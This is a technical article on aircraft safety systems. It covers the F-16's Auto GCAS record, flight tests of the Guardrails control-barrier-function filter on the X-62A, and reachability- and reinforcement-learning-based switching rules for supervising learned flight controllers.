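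### Saves in service

In May 2016, a student pilot flying an F-16 over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn of nearly 9 g. Hobbs and colleagues write that the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds before Auto GCAS recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Thuloweit reports in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* that the system had saved four pilots by that August.

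The Air Force Research Laboratory's undated web page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists the highest official count, 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014. The laboratory's earlier count was 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, with the most recent save in July 2020. In 2012, the Air Force had expected the system to save 14 F-16s and 10 people over the remaining life of the fleet. The number of people saved had already exceeded that forecast by 2020.

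Calling an event a save requires a judgement about what would have happened without the system. In both 2020 saves, the pilots woke during the pull-up and helped fly it. The Air Force Safety Center told Popular Science that the pilots' actions alone would have come too late (*Two fighter pilots passed out over Nevada last year*). The system activated at about 2,600 feet above the ground in one case and 4,000 feet in the other. The formula gives those heights for 60-degree dives at roughly 435 and 550 knots, though the real dives may have been different.

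Not every pilot who passes out in an F-16 without Auto GCAS dies. *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (NOWnews, 2026) describes a Taiwanese pilot who passed out in December 2025 in an F-16 without the system and fell from 20,000 feet to 6,000. The pilot woke after repeated radio calls from a wingman and flew home.

More air forces are adopting such systems. In September 2026, Aviation Week reported that the U.S. Navy was set to install Auto GCAS on F/A-18E/Fs and EA-18s (*U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*). On 2 December, Maariv reported an Israeli contract to fit F-16s with a system that takes over when a crash is imminent (*עסקה בעשרות מיליוני דולרים*).

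### A crash with the landing gear down

An F-16 equipped with Auto GCAS hit the ground on 1 December 2014, within three months of the system's introduction. The U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* describes a night approach to a base in the Middle East. With the landing gear down, the pilot descended from 3,000 feet above sea level to the ground, at 1,680 feet, in 32 seconds, and did not try to stop the descent until the last second.

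Every ground avoidance system on board was working normally. Because the gear handle was down, the aircraft had, as designed, automatically disabled Auto GCAS, two other ground-warning functions and the spoken altitude warning, leaving only a flashing altitude cue on the head-up display.

The aircraft was recoverable almost to the end. It was flying at 216 knots and descending at 2,220 feet per minute. At the 4 g that the pilot reached in the last second, the formula gives a height loss of less than 10 feet in the pull-up, plus 37 feet for each second of delay. A recovery would have worked, but in ASTM's terms the state was outside the coverage because no monitor was active there.

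The gap exists because the aircraft deliberately descends to the ground on every landing, and a system that pulled up each time would make landing impossible. The position of the gear handle is a simple way to tell a landing from an accident, but it doesn't show whether there is a runway below. This aircraft hit the ground 9.5 nautical miles short of one. A system that also compared the aircraft's position with the runway's could keep the protection on for longer, but it would depend on another database that might be wrong.

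The system can also fail if it receives bad data. In January 2026, a Taiwanese F-16 pilot reported a mission computer fault that hid the aircraft's altitude and flight path, and then disappeared over the sea. FlightGlobal's *Taiwan urges faster Auto-GCAS installation after F-16V disappears* explains that Taiwan's older F-16s have analogue flight controls and had not yet received the system. A former F-16 instructor told NOWnews that the system would not have worked anyway, because it takes its data from the same computer.

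A third kind of gap comes from the settings. According to a U.S. Air Force account of the 2016 save, pilots have a checklist item to make sure Auto GCAS is on.

### The 98 per cent estimate

The Air Force Research Laboratory attributes 75 per cent of F-16 deaths to controlled flight into terrain and estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 per cent of these. FlightGlobal had earlier reported that the system could eliminate 95 per cent of such accidents.

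Confirming either estimate requires the number of equipped aircraft that crashed anyway, as well as the number of saves. Shapiro recounts an earlier case of this problem in the programme. In 2003 Mapes, an Air Force pilot and physician, could not use an early accident study because it lacked denominators, and had to obtain the flying hours separately.

If the 98 per cent estimate is right, there should be about 49 saves for every failure. The 2014 crash counts as a failure because the board classed it as controlled flight into terrain. With 11 aircraft saved and one lost, the observed success rate is 92 per cent. But a sample of 12 is compatible with a true rate from about 66 per cent upwards. Even at a true rate of 98 per cent, there would be a 22 per cent chance of at least one failure in 12. Any other loss of an equipped aircraft would lower the observed rate.

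One of the laboratory's experts considers ground collisions "essentially solved" on the equipped F-16s. That fairly describes a large improvement, but the 98 per cent figure is still an estimate.

### From pilots to learned controllers

If a learned controller put an F-16 into a steady 60-degree dive, Auto GCAS should recover the aircraft as it would if a pilot had put it there. The flight tests covered far more extreme attitudes.

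The aircraft's motion during the delay is less certain. Many of the documented saves involved unconscious pilots, who probably made few sudden control inputs. Suppose instead that an aircraft is flying inverted in a 30-degree dive at 415 knots, and its learned controller begins a 5-g pull towards the ground at the start of a one-second delay. The dive steepens to about 45 degrees. Ignoring the time to roll upright, the recovery takes about 1,510 feet of altitude, compared with 852 feet if the aircraft had continued its original motion during the delay. A prediction based only on that original motion would therefore be too low. A designer would have to assume the worst command during the delay, as in the Simplex designs, and accept earlier interventions.

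A learned controller may also need the system much more often. If 600 F-16s each fly 200 hours a year, the ten aircraft saved in roughly the first six years amount to one save per 72,000 flight hours. This rate excludes activations in which the pilot would have recovered anyway. If one recovery in 560 failed, a rate the flight tests cannot rule out, such a fleet would lose an aircraft this way about every 40 million hours. At the same failure rate, a learned controller that needed a recovery every ten hours would lose an aircraft every 5,600 hours.

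A pilot who wakes up in a climb will usually stay away from the ground, but a learned controller may repeat the dive. The handback to a learned controller therefore needs a latch that keeps it from regaining control until the latch is reset.

Designers would also need to reconsider the order of the requirements. Doing nothing when the data are doubtful, or switching the protection off whenever the landing gear is down, is sensible with a competent pilot on board, but without one it leaves the learned controller in sole control of the aircraft. A learned controller won't turn the system off because of false alarms, however, so a designer could set the system to intervene earlier, as long as the aircraft does not have to fly low or in close formation.

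## Flight tests of a safety filter on the X-62A

A complete takeover like Auto GCAS's suits a rare emergency, but an aircraft that spends minutes close to a limit would keep switching between two controllers. In September 2024, a team flew a filter called Guardrails, which changes the pilot's commands gradually as the aircraft approaches a limit. Singletary, Cohen, Molnar and Ames published the results in March 2026 in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*. To their knowledge, these were the first flights of a control barrier function on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft.

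The aircraft was the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16 modified to test new flight controllers. The Air Current reports that the US Air Force Test Pilot School has used it for more than two decades, and that AI controlled it in late 2022 under tight constraints. The Guardrails team designed the filter to supervise AI agents as well as people, but a human pilot flew all of these tests.

### Control barrier functions

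Engineers write the aircraft's motion as

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u,

where f(x) is the motion without any control input and g(x) describes the effect of the command u. A safety function h(x) is zero at a limit and positive on the permitted side, like the functions φᵢ that define the safety limits. It is a control barrier function if, at every state within the limit, the controls can produce some command that satisfies

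dh/dt ≥ −α(h).

Here α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, and the simplest choice is a constant times h. The condition lets the aircraft approach the limit, but more and more slowly. At the limit, h is zero, so dh/dt cannot be negative. The aircraft therefore never crosses the limit if the controller always meets the condition and its commands vary smoothly enough with the state.

Suppose a drone accepts commands for its speed towards a wall, and a filter limits that speed to α(h) = 0.5h, where h is the drone's distance from the wall. The limit is 5 metres per second at 10 metres from the wall and 1 metre per second at 2 metres. If a learned controller commands 8 metres per second at 10 metres, the filter reduces the command to 5, but it would leave a command of 3 unchanged.

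With several controls, many commands may meet the condition, and the usual filter picks the one closest to the original. In every control cycle it solves

minimise |u − u_des|² subject to dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where u_des is the command from the pilot or learned controller. This is a quadratic program, an optimisation problem with a quadratic cost and linear constraints, and a computer can solve a small one very quickly. Molnar, Kannan and colleagues (2024), in *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions*, used such a filter to keep a simulated aircraft clear of other traffic and a geofence at the same time.

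The aircraft's distance from a geofence is an awkward choice for h. Its rate of change depends on speed and heading, which the controls cannot change instantly, so dh/dt contains no command for the filter to adjust. One solution is to define a second function,

h_e = dh/dt + α(h),

and apply the barrier condition to h_e instead. If that still contains no command, engineers can repeat the step. Molnar and colleagues found that the filter needed a careful construction of this kind before it would use acceleration, pitch and roll together to avoid a collision.

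### Limits on the controls

The definition requires that the controls can produce a safe command. No such command exists for the car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, so the distance to the wall is not a control barrier function for a car with real brakes.

Molnar and colleagues left out limits on the controls. They acknowledge that clipping the commands, or relaxing the safety condition when no command can meet it, voids the formal guarantee. Instead, they tuned their controllers until the commands stayed reasonable in simulation. *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits* (2026) shows the problem in simulations of a quadrotor flying among obstacles. When too little acceleration was available, no command satisfied the constraints. Flying faster made the filter intervene more often and more forcefully.

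The solution is to find a function that is positive only where the aircraft can still recover. Guardrails computes this function by simulating a recovery during the flight, as Auto GCAS does, and measuring how close the simulated path comes to the limits.

### A safe set from a simulated recovery

The method starts with S, the set of states within the safety limits, where h(x) ≥ 0. If there are several limits, h is the smallest of their safety functions.

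The designer then chooses a backup set B, which contains the states where h_b(x) ≥ 0. B lies inside S and may be very small, but the recovery controller must be able to keep the aircraft in B indefinitely. For a quadrotor, B could be the states in which the aircraft is almost hovering inside the geofence.

The computer simulates L seconds of the recovery from the current state x. With x_R(t; x) again standing for the state after t seconds, it calculates

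h_I(x) = min{ min over 0 ≤ t ≤ L of h(x_R(t; x)), h_b(x_R(L; x)) }.

The first term is the lowest safety margin along the simulated path. The second checks that the path ends in B. The implicit safe set I contains every state where h_I(x) ≥ 0. It is part of the recoverable region R, but it excludes states from which the recovery would succeed but take longer than L seconds to reach B.

I is invariant under the recovery controller. Suppose the aircraft starts in I and flies the recovery for one second. A new simulation from there follows the rest of the old path, which stays within the limits, and then runs one second past its end. By the end of the old path the aircraft is in B, which it never leaves, so the new path is also safe and the aircraft is still in I. The same argument works for any length of time.

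Engineers could use h_I in the usual quadratic program, but the computer would need to know how a small change in the current state alters every point on the simulated path. According to *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs* (van Wijk, Daş and colleagues, 2025), a system with n states would require it to integrate n equations for the path and another n² for the path's sensitivity in each control cycle. An aircraft with eight states would therefore need 72 equations. Van Wijk and colleagues add that certification requirements may rule out solving a large optimisation problem in flight. Guardrails needs only the value of h_I, so it integrates only the eight equations for the path.

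### The aircraft model and the 180-degree turn

The eight states are the bank angle φ, the pitch angle θ, the heading ψ, three position coordinates, the roll rate P and the load factor N. The filter commands a roll rate u_P and a load factor u_N. At airspeed V,

dφ/dt = P + (Ng/V) sin φ tan θ

dθ/dt = (g/V)(N cos φ − cos θ)

dψ/dt = Ng sin φ / (V cos θ)

dP/dt = (u_P − P)/τ_P

dN/dt = (u_N − N)/τ_N.

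The constants τ_P and τ_N set how quickly the aircraft follows its commands. The other three equations describe the aircraft moving at speed V in the direction it is pointing.

The model treats the aircraft as a point that always flies in the direction of its nose. It leaves out wind and has no equation for airspeed, which Guardrails did not control. Even in this simple model, an engineer would have to differentiate the distance to a geofence four times before the roll-rate command appeared, but Guardrails does not require any of those derivatives.

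The recovery manoeuvre is a 180-degree turn at constant altitude, in whichever direction is shorter. It takes the aircraft away from a geofence without bringing it closer to an altitude limit. In a steady level turn, θ is zero and stays there, so N = 1/cos φ. The heading then changes at a rate of g tan φ / V, and dividing the speed by that rate gives the turn radius:

radius = V²/(g tan φ).

At 200 metres per second, the formulas give the following turns.

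| Bank angle | Load factor | Radius | Time for 180 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45° | 1.4 | 4.1 km | 64 s |
| 60° | 2.0 | 2.4 km | 37 s |
| 75° | 3.9 | 1.1 km | 17 s |

An aircraft flying straight at a geofence gets one full turn radius closer as it turns parallel to the boundary. If it approaches at 30 degrees to the boundary, it gets only 13 per cent of the radius closer, or about 315 metres at 60 degrees of bank. The lowest margin along the path therefore depends strongly on heading, which a filter that measured only distance would not account for.

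The manoeuvre assumes that the aircraft is upright, with less than 90 degrees of bank. In ASTM's terms, inverted flight is outside its coverage.

### Blending the two commands

Guardrails mixes the pilot's command with the recovery controller's:

u = (1 − λ)u_des + λu_R.

The weight λ is 0 when the pilot has full control and 1 when the recovery controller does. It depends on the margin:

λ = e^(−β max(0, h_I)).

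The designer chooses β. A small value makes the filter intervene early and gently, while a large value leaves the pilot's commands nearly unchanged until the aircraft is close to the safety boundary.

Suppose an aircraft is flying straight at a geofence at 200 metres per second. To recover, it would roll to 60 degrees of bank, which takes about two seconds and 400 metres, and then turn, which takes about another 2,350 metres. The pilot keeps the wings level, while the recovery controller would roll at 45 degrees per second. With an invented β of 0.002 per metre, the filter would give the following commands.

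| Distance to geofence | h_I | λ | Roll-rate command |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 m | 2,250 m | 0.01 | 0.5°/s |
| 3,750 m | 1,000 m | 0.14 | 6°/s |
| 3,250 m | 500 m | 0.37 | 17°/s |
| 2,950 m | 200 m | 0.67 | 30°/s |
| 2,750 m | 0 m | 1.00 | 45°/s |

Each row assumes the aircraft is still flying straight at the boundary when it reaches the point in that row. In practice, the earlier commands would already have started to turn it unless the pilot corrected for them.

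The blended command also stays within the control limits if the pilot's command and the recovery command do, because it is a weighted average of the two.

The implicit safe set remains invariant under the blended command. If the aircraft left the set, then from its last moment on the boundary, h_I would be zero or negative and λ would be 1, so the aircraft would be flying the pure recovery manoeuvre. But a recovery that starts on the boundary stays in the set, so the aircraft cannot have left. The proof assumes only that the commands from the pilot or learned controller stay within the permitted range and don't change infinitely fast with the state.

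The team converted the distance to the geofence into a time to collision, and a margin of five seconds is hard to compare with one of 500 feet. The choice of units does not affect the proof, because rescaling a safety function leaves the safe set unchanged. It matters to the pilot because it changes where the filter begins to intervene.

The method comes from drone racing. In *Onboard Safety Guarantees for Racing Drones*, Singletary, Swann and colleagues (2022) ran the filter on a 10-gram microcontroller, which evaluated it in 0.35 milliseconds. In one test, the pilot flew at a virtual wall at 104 kilometres per hour. The drone began braking 15 metres away and stopped 1.7 metres short, which implies an average deceleration of about 3.2 g. No single β suited both fast and slow flight, so the team divided h_I by the speed towards the wall. They also made the recovery controller back away from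 the wall, because a drone that stopped at the boundary would leave the pilot without control and unable to fly away.

### The September 2024 flights

The team flew 14 test points in five flights at Edwards Air Force Base between 9 and 20 September 2024. Guardrails received the pilot's commands, blended them and sent the result to the aircraft's existing control software. In most of the tests, the pilot tried to break the limits.

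In the load-factor test, the limits were 0.2 and 4 g. The pilot pulled hard on the stick, commanding far more than 4 g. Guardrails never commanded more than 4 g, but the measured load factor exceeded that limit by a fraction of a g.

For the altitude test, the team set a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet. The pilot started just under 21,000 feet and pushed against the ceiling for a while, then against the floor. The aircraft stayed within both limits throughout. λ never reached 1, so the pilot always kept some control. When the pilot turned away from a limit, λ fell quickly and the aircraft responded normally.

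In the first geofence test, the pilot flew straight at the boundary. After about 25 seconds, Guardrails' commands began to differ clearly from the pilot's, and the aircraft banked until it was flying parallel to the boundary. For the next 25 seconds or so, the pilot tried to roll aggressively towards the forbidden side, but λ stayed close to 1 and the aircraft hardly rolled.

The remaining tests combined limits. In one, the pilot approached a geofence in a 5-degree descent to reach it and the altitude floor at about the same time. Guardrails banked the aircraft to about 60 degrees and commanded 1 to 3 g to keep it above the floor. The pilot then took over and ended the test.

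The hardest tests added the load-factor limits. In one of them, Guardrails gradually banked the aircraft to 75 degrees at the geofence. Holding altitude at that angle takes 3.9 g, just under the 4-g limit. The pilot tried to roll into the boundary for about 30 seconds, turned away, and then rolled to 75 degrees in the other direction to try again. The aircraft reached the floor at the same time. Guardrails kept it out of the forbidden airspace and let the pilot pull up, but at no more than 4 g. In another test, the pilot repeatedly tried to exceed the limits for ten minutes and never crossed the geofence or the floor.

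The team reports a 100 per cent success rate across 14 test points. Even if those points were independent samples of the situations the filter will face, the true failure rate could be as high as 19 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Auto GCAS had made well over a thousand automatic recoveries before it entered service.

The team also has a commercial interest in the result. According to his biography in the paper, Singletary co-founded the company 3Laws and is its chief executive. SiliconANGLE (2024) describes its main product, Supervisor, as safety software for robots, drones and ground vehicles that grew out of research at Caltech. Automate's trade-show listing, *3Laws Robotics*, advertises "Dynamic Safety Guardrails". The company's funding announcement, *3Laws Secures $4.1M in Seed Funding to Enable Safe Unsupervised Robot Operation*, also names Ames as a founder, which his biography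 in the paper does not mention. The Test Pilot School's involvement makes the flight records more credible, but people with a stake in the product wrote the account of which tests succeeded, and they counted tests in which the load factor exceeded its limit.

### Oscillation and early activation

While the pilot was pushing against the altitude limits, the aircraft bobbed gently up and down. As it approached a limit, λ rose and the recovery controller pushed the aircraft back, which lowered λ and gave the pilot's command more effect again. The team could have reduced the oscillation by taking more authority away from the pilot near the limit or by using a stronger recovery manoeuvre, but they considered it more important for the pilot to keep adequate control there.

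van Wijk and colleagues, who include Molnar and Ames, produced a worse oscillation in a simulation with the same eight-state model. As the aircraft pushed against a geofence, λ switched between 0 and 1 and the bank angle swung back and forth. They blame the exponential weight, which a designer has to tune by hand.

Their alternative calculates the smallest weight λ that meets the barrier condition at each point on the simulated path, then uses the largest of these weights. At each point, let a be the amount by which the pilot's command satisfies the condition (negative if it falls short), and let b be the improvement from switching fully to the recovery command. The weight must satisfy a + λb ≥ 0, so if a is −2 and b is 8, λ must be at least 0.25. This calculation needs no optimisation software. The method removed the oscillation in the simulation and requires 24 equations, compared with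 72 for the full quadratic program.

Singletary and colleagues had found the opposite in a simulated inverted pendulum. With more aggressive settings, the optimisation-based filter oscillated at the boundary and the blended one did not. Tuning may therefore matter as much as the type of filter.

The Guardrails team found that the filter activated relatively far from the altitude floor. In a 5-degree dive at 200 metres per second, the pull-up formula used for Auto GCAS gives a height loss of only about 110 feet for a 2-g recovery with a one-second delay. But one of the filter's objectives was to change the load factor so gradually that the pilot would feel nothing abrupt, which requires starting early. Because the exponential weight never reaches exactly zero, the filter always slightly dilutes the pilot's command, which makes it hard to say what counts as a nuisance activation.

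### How far the formal guarantee extends

The team writes that Guardrails lets the jet fly with "formal guarantees of safety". The proof is sound under its assumptions, but several of them are doubtful for the X-62A.

The load-factor overshoot shows this most directly. Guardrails clamped the load-factor command between 0.2 and 4 g, rather than using a simulated recovery as it did for altitude and position. The clamp is enough in the model, where the load factor moves steadily towards the command and never goes past it, but on the real aircraft it did go past. The team says that the actual response is much more complicated than the model, and that a margin on the command would eliminate the violations. Another option is to treat the load factor as a state to protect, with a better model of the response. Both are reasonable, but a designer would need flight data to choose the margin.

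Airspeed is a more serious omission. The team mentions rapid losses of speed in some tests and suggests adding limits on pitch and angle of attack. In the model, the aircraft can make a level turn at 75 degrees of bank at any speed. But an aircraft that needs at least 130 knots to hold altitude with its wings level would need 255 knots in that turn, because its wings would have to produce 3.9 times the lift. At a lower speed, the simulation would predict a turn that the aircraft could not fly, and h_I could be positive with no recovery available.

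Wind moves the aircraft relative to a geofence, which is fixed to the ground. A quarter turn at 60 degrees of bank and 200 metres per second takes about 18 seconds. A wind of 30 metres per second towards the boundary would carry the aircraft about 550 metres further in that time, almost a quarter of the turn radius. Guardrails starts each simulation from the aircraft's current position, so past drift does not accumulate, but it leaves out drift during the turn ahead.

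The proof also assumes a backup set that lies within the safety limits and that the aircraft never leaves. The team's example is the set of states in which the aircraft has completed its 180-degree turn, defined by heading alone. But an aircraft can have the right heading and still be descending through the altitude floor. The team also omits the details of the recovery controller it flew, so nobody else can check the assumption. Van Wijk and colleagues prove the assumption for a different recovery in the same model, in which the aircraft circles indefinitely at a safe distance from the geofence. Their proof covers only an aircraft already in exactly that steady turn. In practice, they suggest using a small region around it, which would need its own proof.

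Daş, van Wijk and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions*, again with Molnar and Ames, propose a correction for model errors that make the true recovery differ from the simulated one. They put a bound on the difference between the two paths and tighten the safety conditions by that amount. For a constant model error d, their bound after t seconds has the form

(d/k)(e^(kt) − 1),

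where k measures how quickly neighbouring paths can diverge. With an error of 1 metre per second and a k of 0.2 per second, the bound is 32 metres after 10 seconds but over 8 kilometres after 37 seconds, the time for a 180-degree turn at 60 degrees of bank. A correction of that size would leave no usable airspace near a geofence. Daş and colleagues reduce d by estimating the unknown properties of the vehicle while it operates, and demonstrate the method on a model quadrotor. A shorter recovery manoeuvre would help even more. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) deals with errors in the measured state, which the basic method assumes to be exact.

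The Guardrails team defends its simple model by noting that aerospace engineers routinely design controllers with simplified models. It also cites theoretical results that extend safety from a simplified model to the full system, and successful tests on drones, four-legged robots and hopping robots. These are good reasons to expect the filter to work, and it did work for position and altitude. But the team says only that the theoretical results "may be employed" for the aircraft, and does not work out the error bounds needed to apply them. The safety proof therefore covers only the model, and the flights provide evidence that the aircraft behaved much like the model in the situations tested.

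### From a test pilot to a learned controller

These flights are a better guide to how the filter would handle a faulty learned controller than most of the cases so far, because the test pilots were trying to break the limits rather than fly safely. A learned controller could still issue commands that no pilot tried, such as rapid reversals timed to make the oscillation worse. It might also fly the aircraft into states where the model is inaccurate, for example by slowing down before turning towards a geofence.

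Some of these design choices would not make sense on an uncrewed aircraft. The team accepted oscillation near the altitude limits so that the pilot would keep some control, and started interventions early so that the pilot would not feel them. Without a pilot on board, a designer could use a larger β and a harder recovery manoeuvre, and let the learned controller fly closer to the limits before the filter intervened.

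A designer would also have to add a rule for when to stop using the learned controller. The pilots eventually turned away from the geofence and regained full control. A learned controller that never turned away could keep the aircraft flying along the boundary, with λ close to 1, until it ran short of fuel. This resembles ASTM's scenario (c), in which the aircraft stays within its bounds but does not return to normal operation. Guardrails has no latch, so another component would have to detect that the aircraft was stuck and switch to a controller that could fly it home.

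## Choosing the switching rule by reachability or reinforcement learning

Unlike Guardrails, which shifts control gradually, a Simplex design hands over control all at once and needs a rule for when to do so. Engineers usually derive that rule from a model of the aircraft. In 2020 and 2023, two research teams instead trained the rule by reinforcement learning, hoping to let the unverified controller fly for longer without making the aircraft less safe. The unverified controllers in both studies were conventional, so the switching rule was the only learned part.

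### Looking ahead to the next check

A forward reachable set contains every state the aircraft could reach from its present state within a given time. If the sensors leave the present state uncertain, the calculation starts from all the states the aircraft might be in. The lookahead rule lets the learned controller continue only if every state the aircraft could reach by the next check is recoverable and the aircraft cannot break a safety limit before then.

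The car from the earlier example is moving at 20 metres per second, 40 metres from the wall, with brakes that slow it at 8 metres per second squared. The brakes now act at once, but the monitor checks only every half second, and the driver can accelerate at up to 4 metres per second squared. By the next check, the car could be 29.5 metres from the wall and moving at 22 metres per second, and it would need 30.25 metres to stop. The monitor therefore has to brake now. The driver may continue only if the car is at least 40.75 metres away, compared with 35 metres when the car held its speed.

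The size of the reachable set depends on which commands the monitor allows for. Allowing for the worst possible command protects against any pilot or controller, including a recently retrained learned controller. Simulating the controller that is actually flying gives a much smaller reachable set and fewer interventions, but the protection then holds only if the controller behaves as it did in the simulation.

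A common shortcut is to check the predicted states against the safety limits instead of the recoverable region. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) uses a three-state system to show why this fails. One step of the unverified controller leads to a state that, like that of the car two feet from the wall, is within the limits but can no longer be kept there. Predicting further ahead does not help, because the path from such a state to a violation can always be longer than the prediction. Checking against the recoverable region works because either the monitor has just confirmed that the unverified controller's next state is in the region, or the recovery controller is flying and keeps the system there.

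*Formally Verified Switching Logic for Recoverability of Aircraft Controller* (Lal, McKinnis and colleagues, 2021) used one-step lookahead to supervise a neural network flying a simulated fixed-wing aircraft. The recovery controller was a linear quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard design that multiplies the state by fixed gains. Experts had defined a safe zone from past flights without problems. The team enlarged it by running the recovery controller's equations backwards in time to find states from which the aircraft could return to the zone within a chosen time. With a larger zone, the network flew more of the route. The network flew ordinary patterns so steadily that the team needed an oddly shaped route with sharp turns to trigger the switch.

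However, the enlarged zone gives a weaker guarantee than the recoverable region R, because it ensures that the aircraft returns in time but not that it avoids a stall on the way. The calculation also uses a linear model, which describes a stalled wing poorly.

### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

R is specific to one recovery controller. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability finds the largest region that any controller could achieve, along with the controller that achieves it. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) explains the calculation as a game. One player flies the aircraft and tries to keep it within its limits, while the other controls the disturbance, such as wind or a second aircraft, and tries to push the aircraft out. The second player can respond instantly to each control choice, so the result covers the worst case.

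Let φ(x) be the smallest safety margin in state x, and let W₀(x) = φ(x). On a grid of states, the computer works backwards one time step at a time:

Wₖ₊₁(x) = min{ φ(x), max over u of min over d of Wₖ(x′) },

where x′ is the state one step later under control u and disturbance d. Wₖ(x) is the smallest margin that the aircraft will have over the next k steps if both players make their best choices. The states where it stays at zero or above, however large k becomes, form the largest recoverable region. For the car, the method gives the stopping condition d ≥ v²/(2a) again. To find R for an existing recovery controller, engineers replace the maximum over u with that controller's command.

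Unlike an ellipsoid, the resulting region can have any shape, and the aircraft's equations can be nonlinear. But the grid grows exponentially with the number of states. With 100 points per dimension, two states need 10,000 cells and six states need 10¹². At four bytes per cell, the six-state grid would take 4 terabytes, and a grid for the eight-state model of the X-62A would take 40,000 terabytes. *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control* (2026) puts the practical limit for grid methods at fewer than six dimensions.

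Neural networks can replace the grid. In *ConDR*, Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026) trained one to err on the side of classifying states as unsafe. In simulated encounters between two aircraft with simplified turning motion, it classified fewer than 0.1 per cent of the unsafe states as safe. An earlier network, DeepReach, misclassified 0.2 per cent in the three-state version of the problem and 1.2 per cent in the six-state version.

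Even so, an opponent can find the remaining errors. In the six-state version, the pursuing aircraft followed a strategy computed to cause a collision. Collisions occurred in 16 per cent of flights without a filter and 7.8 per cent with the new filter, although the grid solution had confirmed that every flight began in a safe state. With three cooperating vehicles and nine states, where no grid solution exists for comparison, the collision rate fell from 15.5 to 4.2 per cent. Givens and colleagues prove that an exact solution to their modified equation would never classify an unsafe state as safe. For the trained network, they can bound the error on only 99 per cent of the sampled states, with 99.9 per cent confidence. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) reports accurate results on test problems with up to 80 dimensions, so problem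 size is becoming less of an obstacle than proving that a trained network is correct.

### A one-way switch to a parachute

*Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer, 2020) studied a simulated six-rotor drone that had to stay inside a box-shaped corridor. A conventional path-following autopilot flew the drone. Recovery meant turning off the rotors and opening a parachute, which ended the flight.

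They framed the switching problem as a Markov decision process, a standard model of repeated decisions with uncertain outcomes. At each step, the switch either lets the drone continue or deploys its parachute. Leaving the corridor carries a penalty of 1, deploying carries a penalty of α, and staying inside carries none. If α is 0.1, deployment is worthwhile once the chance of leaving exceeds about 10 per cent, ignoring any chance that the drone drifts out under the parachute. The designer's choice of α therefore determines how the switch trades safety against completed missions.

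The simulator had more than 250 variables, but the team gave the switch only nine inputs: three distances to the edge of the corridor, three components of velocity, two of wind, and whether the parachute was open. The switch estimates the value of each action as a weighted sum of these inputs, so the model has 18 weights. Lazarus and colleagues ruled out deep neural networks because they are hard to verify.

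Training was awkward because the switch can deploy the parachute only once per flight. Reinforcement learning normally tries random actions to discover their effects. If the switch chose at random 1 per cent of the time, and half of those choices were to deploy, more than 99 per cent of 1,000-step flights would end with the parachute deployed, leaving very few completed missions to learn from. The team therefore started the training with flights by a simple rule that deployed the parachute whenever the drone came within a set distance of the edge.

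The wind varied randomly, and without protection the drone left the corridor on about a quarter of its flights. The learned switch consistently balanced staying inside the corridor against avoiding unnecessary deployments better than the distance rule did. Lazarus and colleagues published this result as a curve, without numerical failure rates. The distance rule was also a weak baseline, since it ignored speed and wind.

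The simple model also has a drawback. A drone is in danger if it flies east near the east wall or west near the west wall, but a weighted sum gives eastward speed the same weight in both places, so it cannot get all four combinations of wall and direction right. Adding the product of distance and speed as another input would fix this. The flaw may have mattered little on the single route that the team tested, but a switch for general use would need the fix. The parachute model would need work too, because it adds drag only vertically. A real drone descending 100 metres at 5 metres per second in a 10-metre-per-second wind could drift 200 metres sideways.

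### Searching for the optimal switch

Miller and colleagues wanted a switch that never gives up safety for performance and that improves on the lookahead rule, which is safe but sometimes intervenes unnecessarily.

An unverified controller might regularly dive into a narrow valley. The lookahead rule would forbid the dive because the recovery controller could not climb out from the bottom. But if the unverified controller pulls out every time, the best rule is never to intervene. The paper's second three-state example has this structure. Without intervention, however, the aircraft's safety at the bottom of the valley depends entirely on the unverified controller.

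In their version of the problem, the switch earns a reward at each step, such as 1 whenever the unverified controller is flying. Later rewards count for less, by a factor γ per step. The goal is to earn the most reward among all the rules that never enter an unsafe state. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises only a single total, so Miller and colleagues "shape" the reward by adding a penalty for every unsafe state. For a system with n states and a maximum reward of r_max per step, the penalty is

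r_max / (γⁿ(1 − γ)).

This penalty is just large enough. A run can earn at most r_max/(1 − γ). If the rule and the n-state system are both deterministic, a run that ever becomes unsafe does so within its first n steps, because after that it only repeats itself. Within those steps, discounting doesn't shrink the penalty below that maximum, so every unsafe run has a negative total, while safe runs total zero or more. If the best achievable total isn't negative, the rule that achieves it is therefore safe and earns the most reward of any safe rule.

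The guarantee assumes a finite number of states, nonnegative rewards, a known starting state and a rule that is exactly optimal for the shaped reward. Each state and choice of controller must lead to one fixed next state. (A version for random outcomes needs a larger penalty, based on the least likely path.) The unverified controller is part of those fixed transitions, so the guarantee also assumes that it behaves in service exactly as it did in training. Retraining it would void the guarantee.

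The experiments did not meet these conditions. The states were continuous, and the switch was a neural network trained with proximal policy optimisation, which does not guarantee an optimal result. The team also replaced n in the formula with the length of a training flight, at most 400 steps, which gives a penalty of about 1,500 with their γ of 0.995. Even a grid of four variables with 32 values each has about a million states, and the theorem's penalty for that grid would have nearly 2,300 digits, too many for ordinary computer arithmetic. The evidence that the network is safe therefore comes from tests the team ran after each round of training, keeping the best performer among the versions that passed.

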